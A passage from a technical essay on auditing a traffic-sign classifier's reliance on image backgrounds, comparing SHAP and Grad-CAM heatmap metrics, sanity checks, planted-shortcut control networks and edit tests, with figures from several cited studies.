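The second bracket is how much the score rises when region *i* is added to the regions in *S*. The first bracket weights these rises so that the sum is their average over every order in which the regions could be added. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that this is the only way to assign each region a fixed contribution while meeting three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score, a missing region must get zero, and a region's contribution must not fall if the network changes so that adding the region raises the score more, whichever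 other regions are present.

A grid of 7 by 7 squares has 2⁴⁹ possible sets of visible squares, about 560 trillion, so Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the network on only a sample of them. It then fits a linear formula in which each visible square adds a fixed amount to the score, weighting the sampled sets so that the fitted amounts approximate the Shapley values.

SHAP alters the image, so its evidence comes from intervention, whereas Grad-CAM's comes from association. But SHAP averages over many alterations, which loses information that a feature requirement may need. Suppose a stop sign has two regions, one containing the outline and the other the letters, and two networks each give "stop" a score of either 0 or 1.

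| | Both blank | Outline visible | Letters visible | Both visible | Value of each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either region is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Both regions are required | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The two networks have identical heatmaps, but only the second passes the necessity test. SHAP values therefore cannot determine whether a network meets a requirement that defines importance as necessity.

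SHAP's results also depend on the choice of baseline. If a network uses dark corners as a sign of woodland, replacing those corners with black barely changes its score, so SHAP gives them little importance. A white or grey baseline would expose the shortcut. Lundberg and Lee describe another option, used by the earlier method LIME, of filling a missing region with the average of its neighbours. All of these fillings create patchwork images unlike anything in the training data, and the network's scores on them may be erratic.

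### From a heatmap to a number

To measure how much importance falls on the background, a tester needs a mask that labels each pixel as sign or background. GTSRB has no masks, but it gives the box around each sign, so a tester could draw an approximate mask from the box and the shape in the feature table. Measures that use such a mask include relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy, both from Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*.

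| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Importance mass inside the mask (relevance mass accuracy) | Importance on the sign divided by importance on the whole image |
| Background share | 1 minus the importance mass inside the mask |
| Top-ranked pixels inside the mask (relevance rank accuracy) | If the sign has *K* pixels, the fraction of the *K* most important pixels that lie on it |
| Pointing game | The fraction of images in which the single most important pixel lies on the sign |

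The mass and the background share carry the same information and best suit a requirement about exclusion, because they count all positive importance. The ranking doesn't reflect how large the differences in importance are. The pointing game uses only the peak, so a network could put 60% of the importance on the background and still score a hit, provided the background importance was spread thinly.

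Arras and colleagues chose these measures over a common alternative, the overlap between the hot region and the object's outline. Overlap rewards a heatmap for covering the whole object, so a classifier that needs only the digits of a speed limit sign would score lower for not using the white space around them.

However, they devised their measures to compare explanation methods, so they needed a task in which the correct location of the importance was known. They used computer-generated scenes of coloured solids on a plain grey surface, with questions about particular objects. Since the surface carried no information, they could assume the network was sound and count importance outside the relevant objects against the explanation method. A feature test uses the same arithmetic but counts that importance against the network, which relies on the method being sound. A high background share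 alone cannot show which of them is at fault, so a tester has to check the method separately.

### Discs, triangles and centred crops

The raw share also depends on how much of the image the sign covers. A disc whose diameter is 80% of the width of a square crop covers 50% of the crop. If 80% of the importance falls on the disc, the background share is 20%. Per unit of area, the sign has 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and the background has 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the density ratio is 1.6/0.4 = 4. On average, a pixel of the sign carries four times as much importance as a pixel of the background. A heatmap that spreads importance evenly over the image has a density ratio of 1.

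A disc fills π/4, or about 79%, of its bounding box, and a triangle fills half. For a crop that is exactly the bounding box, the next table gives the background share for an even heatmap and for one with a density ratio of 4.

| Shape | Part of the box it fills | Background share, even heatmap | Background share, density ratio 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagon | 83% | 17% | 5% |
| Disc | 79% | 21% | 6% |
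| Triangle, or square on its point | 50% | 50% | 20% |

A single limit on the raw share treats classes unequally. With a limit of 10%, a network with a density ratio of 4 throughout would pass on every speed-limit sign and fail on every warning triangle. With a limit of 25%, a uniform heatmap would pass on the discs. Setting a fairer limit is part of choosing the pass mark. The density ratio removes this effect of area, but it is unstable when the crop contains very little background, because the result then depends on a few pixels.

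Neither the background share nor the pointing game corrects for the sign being in the centre of the crop. A faulty explanation method might always mark the middle 3 by 3 cells of the 7 by 7 grid, whatever the image and the network. For the disc that covers half the crop, all nine cells would lie on the sign, so the background share would be 0 and the pointing game would record a hit every time. For a triangle of the same width and height, the share would be about 16%, which would still look acceptable. Arras and colleagues cite the same weakness in the pointing game, where a method that always points at the centre of the image does well.

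This problem could affect the audit's centred heatmaps. To measure how much of a good score comes from the cropping, a tester can score a fixed central blob against the same masks. Only the heatmaps' improvement over the blob's score is evidence about the network. An even better test would use crops that place the sign off-centre.

### Images that come with masks

Drawing thousands of masks by hand is slow. Computer-generated images avoid this work because the software that renders them can also record which pixels belong to the sign. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 105,500 such images, with 500 for each of 211 classes of German traffic sign. Of these classes, 43 correspond to those of GTSRB. Every image comes with a mask and a record of the settings used to generate it, such as the surroundings and the amount of blur.

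They trained a generative network on more than 200 worn signs, then used it to add scratches, dirt and faded paint to clean templates. A simulator placed each sign in one of 327 photographed surroundings and added shadows, lens effects, noise and exposure errors. A classifier trained on these images correctly identified 98.3% of real GTSRB photographs, compared with 99.9% for one trained on GTSRB itself. This is good evidence that the images are realistic enough for training. The paper rightly warns that test images must meet a higher standard, because an effect measured on them must carry over to real photographs.

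One of its experiments comes close to the measurement missing from the audit. The team computed Kernel SHAP heatmaps for a ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB, the same architecture and training dataset as the audited classifier, using synthetic images with three levels of motion blur. They reported a pixel ratio, their name for the share of importance inside the mask, of 0.74 without blur, 0.63 with medium blur and 0.58 with strong blur, so the background share rose from 26% to 37% and then 42%.

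Sielemann and colleagues interpret the rise as a decline in explanation quality, alongside a decline in the network's robustness. But blur also spreads the sign's colours past its edge, so some of the importance now counted as background may still come from the sign. Even the 26% on sharp images is hard to judge without a comparison. The network may be using the surroundings, or 26% may be normal for a sound network under this method.

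### Six datasets that differ in their backgrounds

Several of the same researchers, most of them at the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, then examined whether a low background share distinguishes a "healthy" classifier from one that has learned shortcuts (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*). This is hard to settle with real photographs, because nobody can remove the link between signs and their surroundings without changing something else.

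They generated six datasets with the same 82 classes, which include those of GTSRB. In the three correlated datasets, each sign stands where the German traffic code makes it most likely, so wild-animal signs appear in the countryside and signs warning of children appear in towns. In the other three, the software picks the surroundings at random. Both kinds use the same 70 urban and 70 natural scenes.

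Within each group of three, the datasets differ in camera angle. The first shows every sign from the front. The second varies the camera's sideways angle randomly with a standard deviation of 13.3 degrees, and the third doubles that, with smaller variations in tilt. Each dataset has 500 training and 600 test images per class, for a total of 541,200 images across the six.

The team trained three networks on each dataset: the older ResNet50 and two sizes of a modern convolutional design, ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny. They computed heatmaps with both Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP on 16,400 frontal test images with correlated backgrounds. For Kernel SHAP they used squares of 32 by 32 pixels, a baseline of zero and 1,000 samples per image. The paper describes the denominator of the pixel ratio once with absolute values and once with positive values only. The table below uses the positive-only version,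 converts the ratios to background shares and covers the networks trained on frontal images.

| Network | Kernel SHAP, random backgrounds | Kernel SHAP, correlated backgrounds | Grad-CAM, random backgrounds | Grad-CAM, correlated backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 34.1% | 36.7% | 45.3% | 41.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 36.4% | 38.1% | 18.5% | 31.3% |
| ResNet50 | 25.8% | 26.9% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

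Training on correlated backgrounds usually raised the background share, which fits the hypothesis. Across all three camera settings, the share rose in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP, by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points, and in seven of nine with Grad-CAM, by 0.4 to 12.8 points. The confidence intervals are narrow, but they cover only the variation between images. The heatmaps come from a single training run per network and dataset, so some of the smaller differences could be due to the random starting values in training.

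The explanation method affected the background share much more than the backgrounds did. For models trained on random backgrounds, the share measured with Kernel SHAP was twice the Grad-CAM figure for ConvNeXt-Tiny and three times for ResNet50. Which ConvNeXt appeared to rely more on the background also depended on the method. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that background importance rises with the number of trainable parameters, but in their Kernel SHAP results the larger ConvNeXt has a lower background share than the smaller one in all six training conditions. A background share therefore means little without the method and settings used to measure it.

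The share also varied with the sign's shape. For ConvNeXt-Small trained on random backgrounds and frontal images, Kernel SHAP gave 26% on rectangular signs, 33% on round ones and 38% on triangles. Finer grids of 14 by 14 and 28 by 28 squares gave higher shares overall but the same order. Area alone would produce this order, since a rectangle fills its box, a disc fills 79% and a triangle 50%. The paper mentions no correction for this, so the figures do not show that the network used the surroundings more for triangles.

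A further experiment is harder to explain by area. The team trained networks on signs of only one shape and compared them, on the same test images, with the networks trained on all shapes. The single-shape networks had a lower background share in all nine cases, by 2.7 to 8.0 points, with the largest differences for triangles. According to the paper, a network that has to distinguish shapes must find the boundary between the sign and its surroundings, which makes the pixels just outside the sign informative. A network that handles only triangles does not need the outline. This is plausible, but the single-shape networks also had to distinguish only 25 classes instead of 82, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two changes.

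Changing the task moved the Kernel SHAP figures more than changing the backgrounds did. A network that obeys a requirement to use the sign's shape may thus have a higher background share than one that ignores shape, so a naive limit on that share could fail the network that complies. Widening the mask by a narrow strip would reduce the problem, because importance along the outline would then count as importance on the sign.

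### Accuracy barely changed

The networks gained little accuracy from the surroundings. ConvNeXt-Small, trained on correlated frontal images, classified 99.89% of the correlated test images correctly and 99.80% of those with random backgrounds, a difference of about 44 images out of 49,200. Networks trained on correlated data did consistently better on correlated test images than networks trained on random backgrounds. If there were no real advantage, the chance of such a result was 0.0001 in a permutation test. But for ConvNeXt-Small in the frontal setting, the advantage was only 0.01 percentage points.

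A small effect was to be expected, because the surroundings only divided the 82 sign classes into those typical of towns, those typical of the countryside and those found in both, so they could never identify a particular sign. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that importance on the background need not be harmful and can reflect the training data and the task as well as the quality of learning. Their results support this well, but they do not show that the background share is useless for detecting networks that depend heavily on the surroundings. The study included no such networks, since all of them were nearly perfect even on random backgrounds.

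Once the engineers have ruled out the background, a gain in accuracy doesn't justify using it. The study does change how a share like 26% should be interpreted. ConvNeXt-Small and ConvNeXt-Tiny were trained on the same random backgrounds and were almost equally accurate, but their Grad-CAM background shares were 45% and 18%. A limit of 20% would have failed ConvNeXt-Small and passed ConvNeXt-Tiny, although the training data didn't link signs to their surroundings for either model.

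### Three features in the same pixels

Even a perfect heatmap and a perfect mask would test only part of the audit's requirement, which refers to symbol, colour and shape. A heatmap assigns importance to regions of an image, and these three features largely overlap. The red rim of a speed limit sign shows both its colour and its outline. On a stop sign, the red covers the whole face, including the gaps between the letters. If the heatmap highlights the rim of a speed limit sign, the network could equally well be responding to red or to circles.

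The symbol is the easiest of the three to isolate, because it usually occupies the middle of the sign. A tester could divide the mask into an inner part and a rim and compute the importance of each. The 7 by 7 grid is too coarse for this, but SHAP works with regions of any shape. If the only regions are the inner part, the rim and the background, there are eight combinations to run, so the tester can compute the values exactly.

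*Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) averaged the heatmaps of all correctly classified test images in each class to locate the important parts of each sign. The heatmaps strongly highlighted the pictograms but only sometimes the borders, so the study concludes that the networks did not rely on background artefacts and that the sign's shape gave them little help. There were exceptions where a prohibitory and a warning sign have similar pictograms. For networks trained on the current Austrian pictograms, the shape of the "cycle" sign seemed to matter, whereas other networks put more importance on the shape of "cyclist crossing".

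A cold border is more informative here than a hot one. The outline exists only at the border, so if that area has no importance, the network probably does not use the outline. If the border is hot, the cause could be its colour or its outline, and no measure of location can distinguish the two. To find out which it is, the tester has to change one feature without the other, for example by painting the red rim blue.

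### Still judged by eye

Researchers still often judge heatmaps without measuring anything. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced TS-1M, a collection of more than a million traffic-sign images in 454 categories from around the world, and used it to compare 19 models. They report accuracy to four decimal places, with separate results for rare signs, tiny images and unfamiliar regions, but for Grad-CAM they print heatmaps of a few representative images and describe them in words. They write that the stronger networks "consistently highlight the most informative regions", including digits and contours, while lightweight networks such as ShuffleNetV2 and MobileViT often focus on incomplete or peripheral ones.

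Without a mask or a score, a reader cannot tell how often this happens or whether another observer would agree. The descriptions also do not match the accuracy figures closely. MobileViT, one of the networks whose heatmaps were described as less stable, reached 92.77% on the main test, slightly above the standard ResNet50's 92.60%. The description could still be right, since accuracy and the location of importance are different things, but the mismatch is a good reason to measure both. Zhao and colleagues present the heatmaps as a complement to their quantitative results, which is a fair use of them, but an auditor needs more than heatmaps to give a verdict.

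Unlike a background share, inspection by eye can reveal that a network relies on the wrong part of the foreground. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network did well on similar pictures but reached only 82% accuracy on a more balanced test set. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. After the team added female doctors and male nurses to the training set, while keeping its size the same, accuracy rose to 90%.

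Masking the whole person would not have revealed this shortcut, because the face and hair are part of the person. The equivalent on a traffic sign is a sticker or scratch that appears in many frames of the same physical sign. The importance assigned to it would all fall inside the mask and improve the background share, but someone looking at the heatmap might notice that the hot spot is on the sticker.

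## Checking that the explanation method can detect a violation

A heatmap that stays on the sign is evidence that a network meets the requirement only if a network that breaks the requirement would have failed the same test. Suppose half of all candidate networks use the background, and 95% of the networks that don't use it pass a heatmap test. If 90% of the networks that use the background also pass, a pass raises the probability that a network meets the requirement from 50% to 51%. If only 5% of them pass, a pass raises that probability to 95%. The 2023 audit did not estimate how many networks that use the background would pass its test.

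### Plausible and faithful heatmaps

A heatmap is plausible if it highlights what a person would look at, and faithful if it reflects what the network used. For a 50 km/h sign, a heatmap that highlights the digits is plausible. But if the network relies on the trees in the corner of the image, that heatmap is unfaithful and hides the fault the tester is looking for.

Nobody can check faithfulness on ordinary photographs by comparing the heatmap with the correct one, because the correct heatmap depends on what the network learned, which is unknown (*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, 2026). Like Arras and colleagues, that paper instead uses artificial images whose backgrounds carry no information about the answer. Its images show circles, squares and triangles pasted onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Other checks test for behaviour that no faithful method could have.

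### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such checks. In the first, the tester replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the heatmap each time. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned, and the method fails. In the second, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised the shuffled labels. If its heatmaps look like those of the properly trained network, the method fails because it is insensitive to the link between images and labels.

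Grad-CAM passed, and so did the plain gradient, which measures how fast the class score changes with each pixel. Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave a mixed result. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of its values, but the outline of the bird remained visible. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like some of the heatmaps.

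Grad-CAM passed, but on one of the four similarity measures, its scores for a large photo classifier stayed as high as those of the two methods that failed. The tester should therefore decide beforehand what counts as a change. For a feature requirement, the natural choice is a change in the background share. If a ResNet-18 with random weights has a background share of 20% and the trained one has 18%, the trained network's figure may reflect little more than the cropping.

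The result of a randomisation check also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Even Guided Backpropagation passed, because its heatmaps moved to whichever object determined the label. A traffic-sign crop contains one prominent object, so a method that highlights it both before and after randomisation is not necessarily useless. Testers could add a second object to each crop and require the heatmap to highlight whichever object the network was trained to name.

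### Comparing the maps for the top two classes

An explanation method can depend on the network's weights and still produce the same heatmap for different classes. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, computed two heatmaps for each image, one for the class with the highest score and one for the runner-up. They kept the top 5% of pixels in each and measured the overlap. A method passed on a given network only if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. The table gives their results for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. All the methods except CASE, which is their own, are Grad-CAM or related methods.

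| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks. It passed on DenseNet-201 when Williamson and colleagues computed the heatmaps from the last convolutional layer, but when they used the final normalisation layer instead, only CASE and Score-CAM still passed. A pass therefore applies only to the combination of method, network and layer tested.

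CASE takes a class's gradient, removes the part it shares with the average gradient of the three classes most often confused with it, and otherwise follows Grad-CAM. Because this design directly reduces overlap, the row of passes is weaker evidence than it looks. When Williamson and colleagues blanked out the top 5% of pixels on ResNet-50, the network's confidence fell by 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference well within chance. On VGG-19, LayerCAM and Score-CAM caused significantly larger drops than CASE.

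A tester cannot apply the 50% rule to traffic signs unchanged. The runner-up for a 50 km/h sign will often be another speed limit, and the evidence for both is in the digits, so a faithful method should produce overlapping heatmaps. The resolution is also poor, since 5% of a 7 by 7 grid is about two and a half cells. A fairer check would place a 50 km/h sign and a stop sign side by side in one image and produce a heatmap for each class. If the network's scores respond to both signs but the hot region is in the same place in both heatmaps, the method is unfit for the explainability test.

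### Deleting and inserting pixels

In a deletion test, the tester blanks out pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them, most important first, and records the class score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the score should rise quickly. The tester summarises each test by the area under its score curve and rejects any method whose ranking does no better than a random order.

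Random order is too weak a baseline for GTSRB crops. Blanking out the middle of the image removes the symbol and badly degrades almost any classifier's prediction, so a method that always ranks pixels by their closeness to the centre would do well. The heatmap should be required to outperform that ranking.

The filler matters here, as it does for SHAP. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), how deletion and insertion tests rank explanation methods depends heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. But in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report that their own deletion measures showed consistent trends with black, blurred and noisy fillers. A careful tester would run the test with at least two fillers and reject a method that passes with only one.

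Elisha and colleagues also object that the usual scores measure only a single class, so they cannot show whether a heatmap explains a choice between two. One of their alternatives tracks the difference between two classes' probabilities as the top-ranked pixels are removed, from 10% of the image to 90%. This measure is more useful for speed limits because it can test whether the highlighted pixels make the network classify a sign as 50 rather than 20.

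Some checks labeled "faithfulness" test very little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several that are not equivalent, including one that tests whether the importance values add up to the change in the network's output. SHAP meets that condition by construction, so passing the check doesn't show whether SHAP would reveal a shortcut.

### Comparing several methods

Running two methods on the same images takes little effort, but their background shares are unlikely to match. In the synthetic background study, Kernel SHAP gave the background up to three times the share that Grad-CAM did for the same network. It makes more sense to compare how the methods rank several networks by their use of the background. If Grad-CAM ranks network A above network B and SHAP ranks B above A, at least one of the methods is unfit for this comparison.

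Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence, because related methods share weaknesses. Four of the six methods in the table above failed on ResNet-50. If those four had given the same answer, their agreement would have reflected much the same flaw in each method.

Differences between the heatmaps of two separately trained networks need even more care, because both heatmaps may be right. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be at once faithful to each network, stable from one network to the next, and complete. The octagon and the letters STOP always appear together in GTSRB, so two equally accurate networks can rely on them to different degrees.

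### Planted shortcuts

A more direct check is to build a network with a known fault and see whether the method finds it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

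They then confirmed the fault without using any explanation. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured the fraction that switched to the class tied to the signal, which they called the spurious score. Networks scoring above 0.85 counted as spurious, and networks scoring below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

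The heatmap methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM and SHAP were not included. For images that contain the tag, the table compares each heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the tag. A similarity of 1 is a perfect match, and two unrelated images score close to 0.

| Task | Spurious networks, four methods | Normal networks, four methods |
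|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the ideal slightly better on the normal network (0.76) than on the spurious one (0.71). None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. On images without the tag, the heatmaps were no use for detecting the shortcut, so a tester has to examine images that contain the suspected shortcut and compute the heatmap for the class the shortcut favours.

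In the same study, 200 people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for deployment. Without any explanation, the median rating for spurious networks was 4. Explanations lowered it to 3 among participants who didn't know about the planted signals, which indicates doubt but not rejection. Among participants warned about possible signals, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a decision responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. An auditor who looks through heatmaps without suspecting a particular signal is in much the same position as the uninformed group.

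In a reply the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and offers a score for comparing all types of explanation. The finding of false alarms has held up, though. *Feature salience* (2026) reports that five methods highlighted a watermark regardless of whether it had been associated with one class in the networks' training images, unrelated to class, or absent. The methods apparently assign importance to an object just because it is conspicuous.

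Recent experiments also vary the strength of the shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) planted a coloured block in 0% to 100% of each class's training images, in steps of 10%, and trained a separate network at each rate. A faithful method should follow the networks' growing reliance on the block. TCAV's correlation with the measured reliance was poor, at −0.42 on one dataset and 0.27 on the other. TCAV had done best with the warned participants in 2022, so success in one experiment is evidently a poor guide to success in the next. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) had better results with a method that traces decisions back to pixels in the training images. The share of the method's strongest pixels that fell inside a planted patch rose as the patch became more common.

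### What the impossibility theorem covers

Some of these failures are unavoidable without further knowledge of the network, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved. Their main theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The importance values add up to the difference between the network's output on the image and its average output on the baseline.
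- **Linearity.** If the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, then each feature receives the importance it would get from its own term alone.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The plain gradient does not, and neither does Grad-CAM, which discards negative totals.

The theorem concerns questions about what the network would do if a feature changed within some range around its present value, such as whether the output is sensitive to a watermark or whether a higher income would help a loan applicant. A rule's sensitivity and specificity are the shares of sensitive and insensitive networks, respectively, that it classifies correctly. For any rule that looks only at the importance values, the worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The proof assumes that the baseline extends outside the range and that the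 networks can represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks can.

Suppose that, in a background test, the corners of a crop add to the score for "50" independently of everything else, and that their brightness in real photographs ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, where 0 is black. If the corners of the tested image have brightness 0.5 and the tester uses SHAP with a black baseline, the importance of the corners is the score at brightness 0.5 minus the score at brightness 0.

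- Network A gives the same score at every brightness from 0.3 to 0.7, but 5 points less at 0. The corners get an importance of 5, although no real background changes the score.
- Network B's score swings by several points between 0.3 and 0.7, but happens to be the same at 0.5 and at 0. The corners get an importance of zero, although the network breaks the requirement.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of three standard image collections and tested whether the importance of single pixels predicted the effect of changing them. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did no better on images. A single pixel is a far smaller feature than a background, so these experiments may understate how reliable background shares are, though the theorem extends to groups of features.

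The theorem is about the worst case over all possible networks. It doesn't establish whether SHAP works on networks trained on traffic signs, but control models can help to answer that. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping the importance values and running the network on many altered inputs instead. This requires a lot of computation if the tester assumes nothing. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity, whether a 5% change in ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%.

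### The same task with a different network

The quality of explanations can change even when the task stays the same. In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on GTSRB and on LISA, an American collection with 47 types of sign. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which adds images altered to cause errors, and with pruning, which removes 10 to 20% of the network's weights. For each network, they computed heatmaps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, then ran a deletion test that replaces the deleted pixels with noisy estimates.

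On LISA, removing the pixels that the heatmaps ranked highest reduced accuracy faster for nearly all the pruned VGG-16 networks than for the ordinary one. Suwal and colleagues take this to mean that pruning made the heatmaps more faithful. An ordinary ResNet-18, the design used in the 2023 audit, classified 98.3% of LISA images correctly, but removing its highest-ranked pixels barely affected its accuracy. On GTSRB, the accuracy curves for ordinary and pruned networks overlapped, so pruning had no advantage, and the plain gradient was least faithful on the adversarially trained networks.

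The paper recommends pruning as a way to get better explanations, but its results don't fully support this. A steeper curve could also mean that a pruned network copes less well with missing pixels. Removing random pixels from both networks would help to separate these two possibilities. Suwal and colleagues also describe the pruned networks' heatmaps as clearer, but by their own measure, the concentration of importance hardly changed. On GTSRB, the largest difference from the ordinary network was 0.04, in the wrong direction.

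The flat ResNet-18 curve is the important result for a tester. A method that worked on someone else's traffic-sign classifier may fail on this one, so the checks have to use the network under test or close copies of it. If the carmaker later prunes the network to fit the car's hardware, the tester should repeat the checks.

### A control experiment for the sign requirement

Control models are classifiers trained on purpose to meet or to break the requirement. For the requirement that a sign's background must not affect the decision, the experiment could run as follows:

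1. Choose a planted shortcut, such as a grey-green square in the lower left corner, outside the sign's mask and at least as large as one cell of the heatmap.
2. Train the violating control on images in which every 50 km/h sign has the square and no other sign does.
3. Train the compliant control on signs cut out along their masks and pasted onto random backgrounds, drawn from the same pool for all classes. Add the square to the same share of images in every class, so that it is familiar but useless.
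4. Measure the spurious score of both by adding the square to other signs and counting how many become "50". Adebayo and colleagues' limits of 0.85 and 0.1 are a reasonable start. If the violating control scores too low, cover the digits in some of its training images so that it has to use the square.
5. Compute the background share for 50 km/h signs on both controls, with exactly the method and settings planned for the audited network.

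The violating and compliant control networks should have the same architecture and training settings as the audited network. One of each is too few, because random starting values affect the result. With five of each, the probability that every violating network scores higher than every compliant one by chance is 1 in 252.

The next table gives four possible outcomes, with invented background shares. The audited network was never trained on images with the square, so the tester measures its background share on ordinary images and compares it with the compliant control's share on the same images.

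| Outcome | Violating control, with square | Compliant control, with square | Compliant control, ordinary images | Audited network, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| B | 21% | 19% | 18% | 17% |
| C | 56% | 51% | 18% | 17% |
| D | 55% | 16% | 14% | 35% |

The audited network has a background share of 17% in the first three rows, but this is evidence of compliance only in outcome A, where the method separates the controls and the audited network resembles the compliant one. In outcome B, the method misses a violation that the spurious score has confirmed, so the 17% is not evidence of compliance. In outcome C, the method marks the square whether or not the network uses it, a false alarm that occurred in both the 2022 and the 2026 experiments. A tester who had trained only a violating control would have mistaken this for successful detection.

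Outcome D is harder to judge. The method works, and the audited network's share is well above the compliant control's. The network may use the background to some extent, or it may differ from the control in a harmless way, for example by relying more on the sign's outline. To find out, the tester would have to change the backgrounds and see how the scores respond.

The experiment assumes good faith, since a developer can make a network's explanations look compliant when its decisions are not.

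### Natural shortcuts are subtler

No real collection has a grey-green square on every 50 km/h sign, and natural shortcuts are often less tidy, so a critic could say that finding the square proves little. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cites a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (2026) notes that shortcuts can vary in position, accompany genuine features or appear in only some of the images. But artificial shortcuts can also be hard to detect, as the blur that escaped every heatmap method in 2022 was planted.

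As the critic says, a successful control experiment shows only that the method can find shortcuts about as obvious as the planted one. But if the method fails to detect a bold square that decides the network's answer, it is unlikely to detect a subtler shortcut, such as a faint row of trees.

To make the controls more realistic, the tester could also replace the square in the violating control with trees from real photographs, placed behind the wild-animals signs in 100%, 50%, 20% and 10% of the training images. An average over the whole collection is not sensitive enough to detect shortcuts that affect only a few images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) sums importance over meaningful segments of each image, which could be trees, sky or road in images of signs. This method detected shortcuts present in only a small fraction of cases.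 *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance and uses a statistical test to compare the rankings of three models over a whole dataset.

Such a series establishes the test's detection limit, which is the weakest reliance on the background that it can detect. If the test separates the controls down to a spurious score of 0.3, a pass is evidence against heavier reliance on that kind of background, but a network that changes its answer for one sign in ten could still pass.

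## Changing the sign and watching the decision

In an edit test, the tester changes one feature of the image, keeps the rest fixed and records how the decision changes. This tests directly for violations that a heatmap test can miss. To find out whether a classifier uses the trees behind a sign, the tester replaces them with a wall and runs the classifier again. The four readings of "depend on" describe this kind of intervention, so the tester doesn't have to infer whether the classifier uses a feature from where a heatmap shows importance. The hard part is making the edit, because an edited photograph can differ from a real one in ways nobody intended.

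### Two estimators

Suppose the tester has *n* photographs *x*ᵢ and an edited copy *x*ᵢ′ of each. As before, *f* is the predicted class and *z* is the vector of scores. Classifiers usually turn scores into probabilities that add up to 1 with the softmax formula, *P*_c = e^(*z*_c) / Σₖ e^(*z*ₖ).

For an edit that should change nothing, such as a new background, the natural measure is the share of decisions that stay the same:

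*U* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ′) = *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

The bracket counts as 1 if the two classes agree and 0 if they don't. For an edit that should matter, such as new digits, the tester measures the mean fall in the probability of the original class *c*:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [*P*_c(*x*ᵢ) − *P*_c(*x*ᵢ′)]

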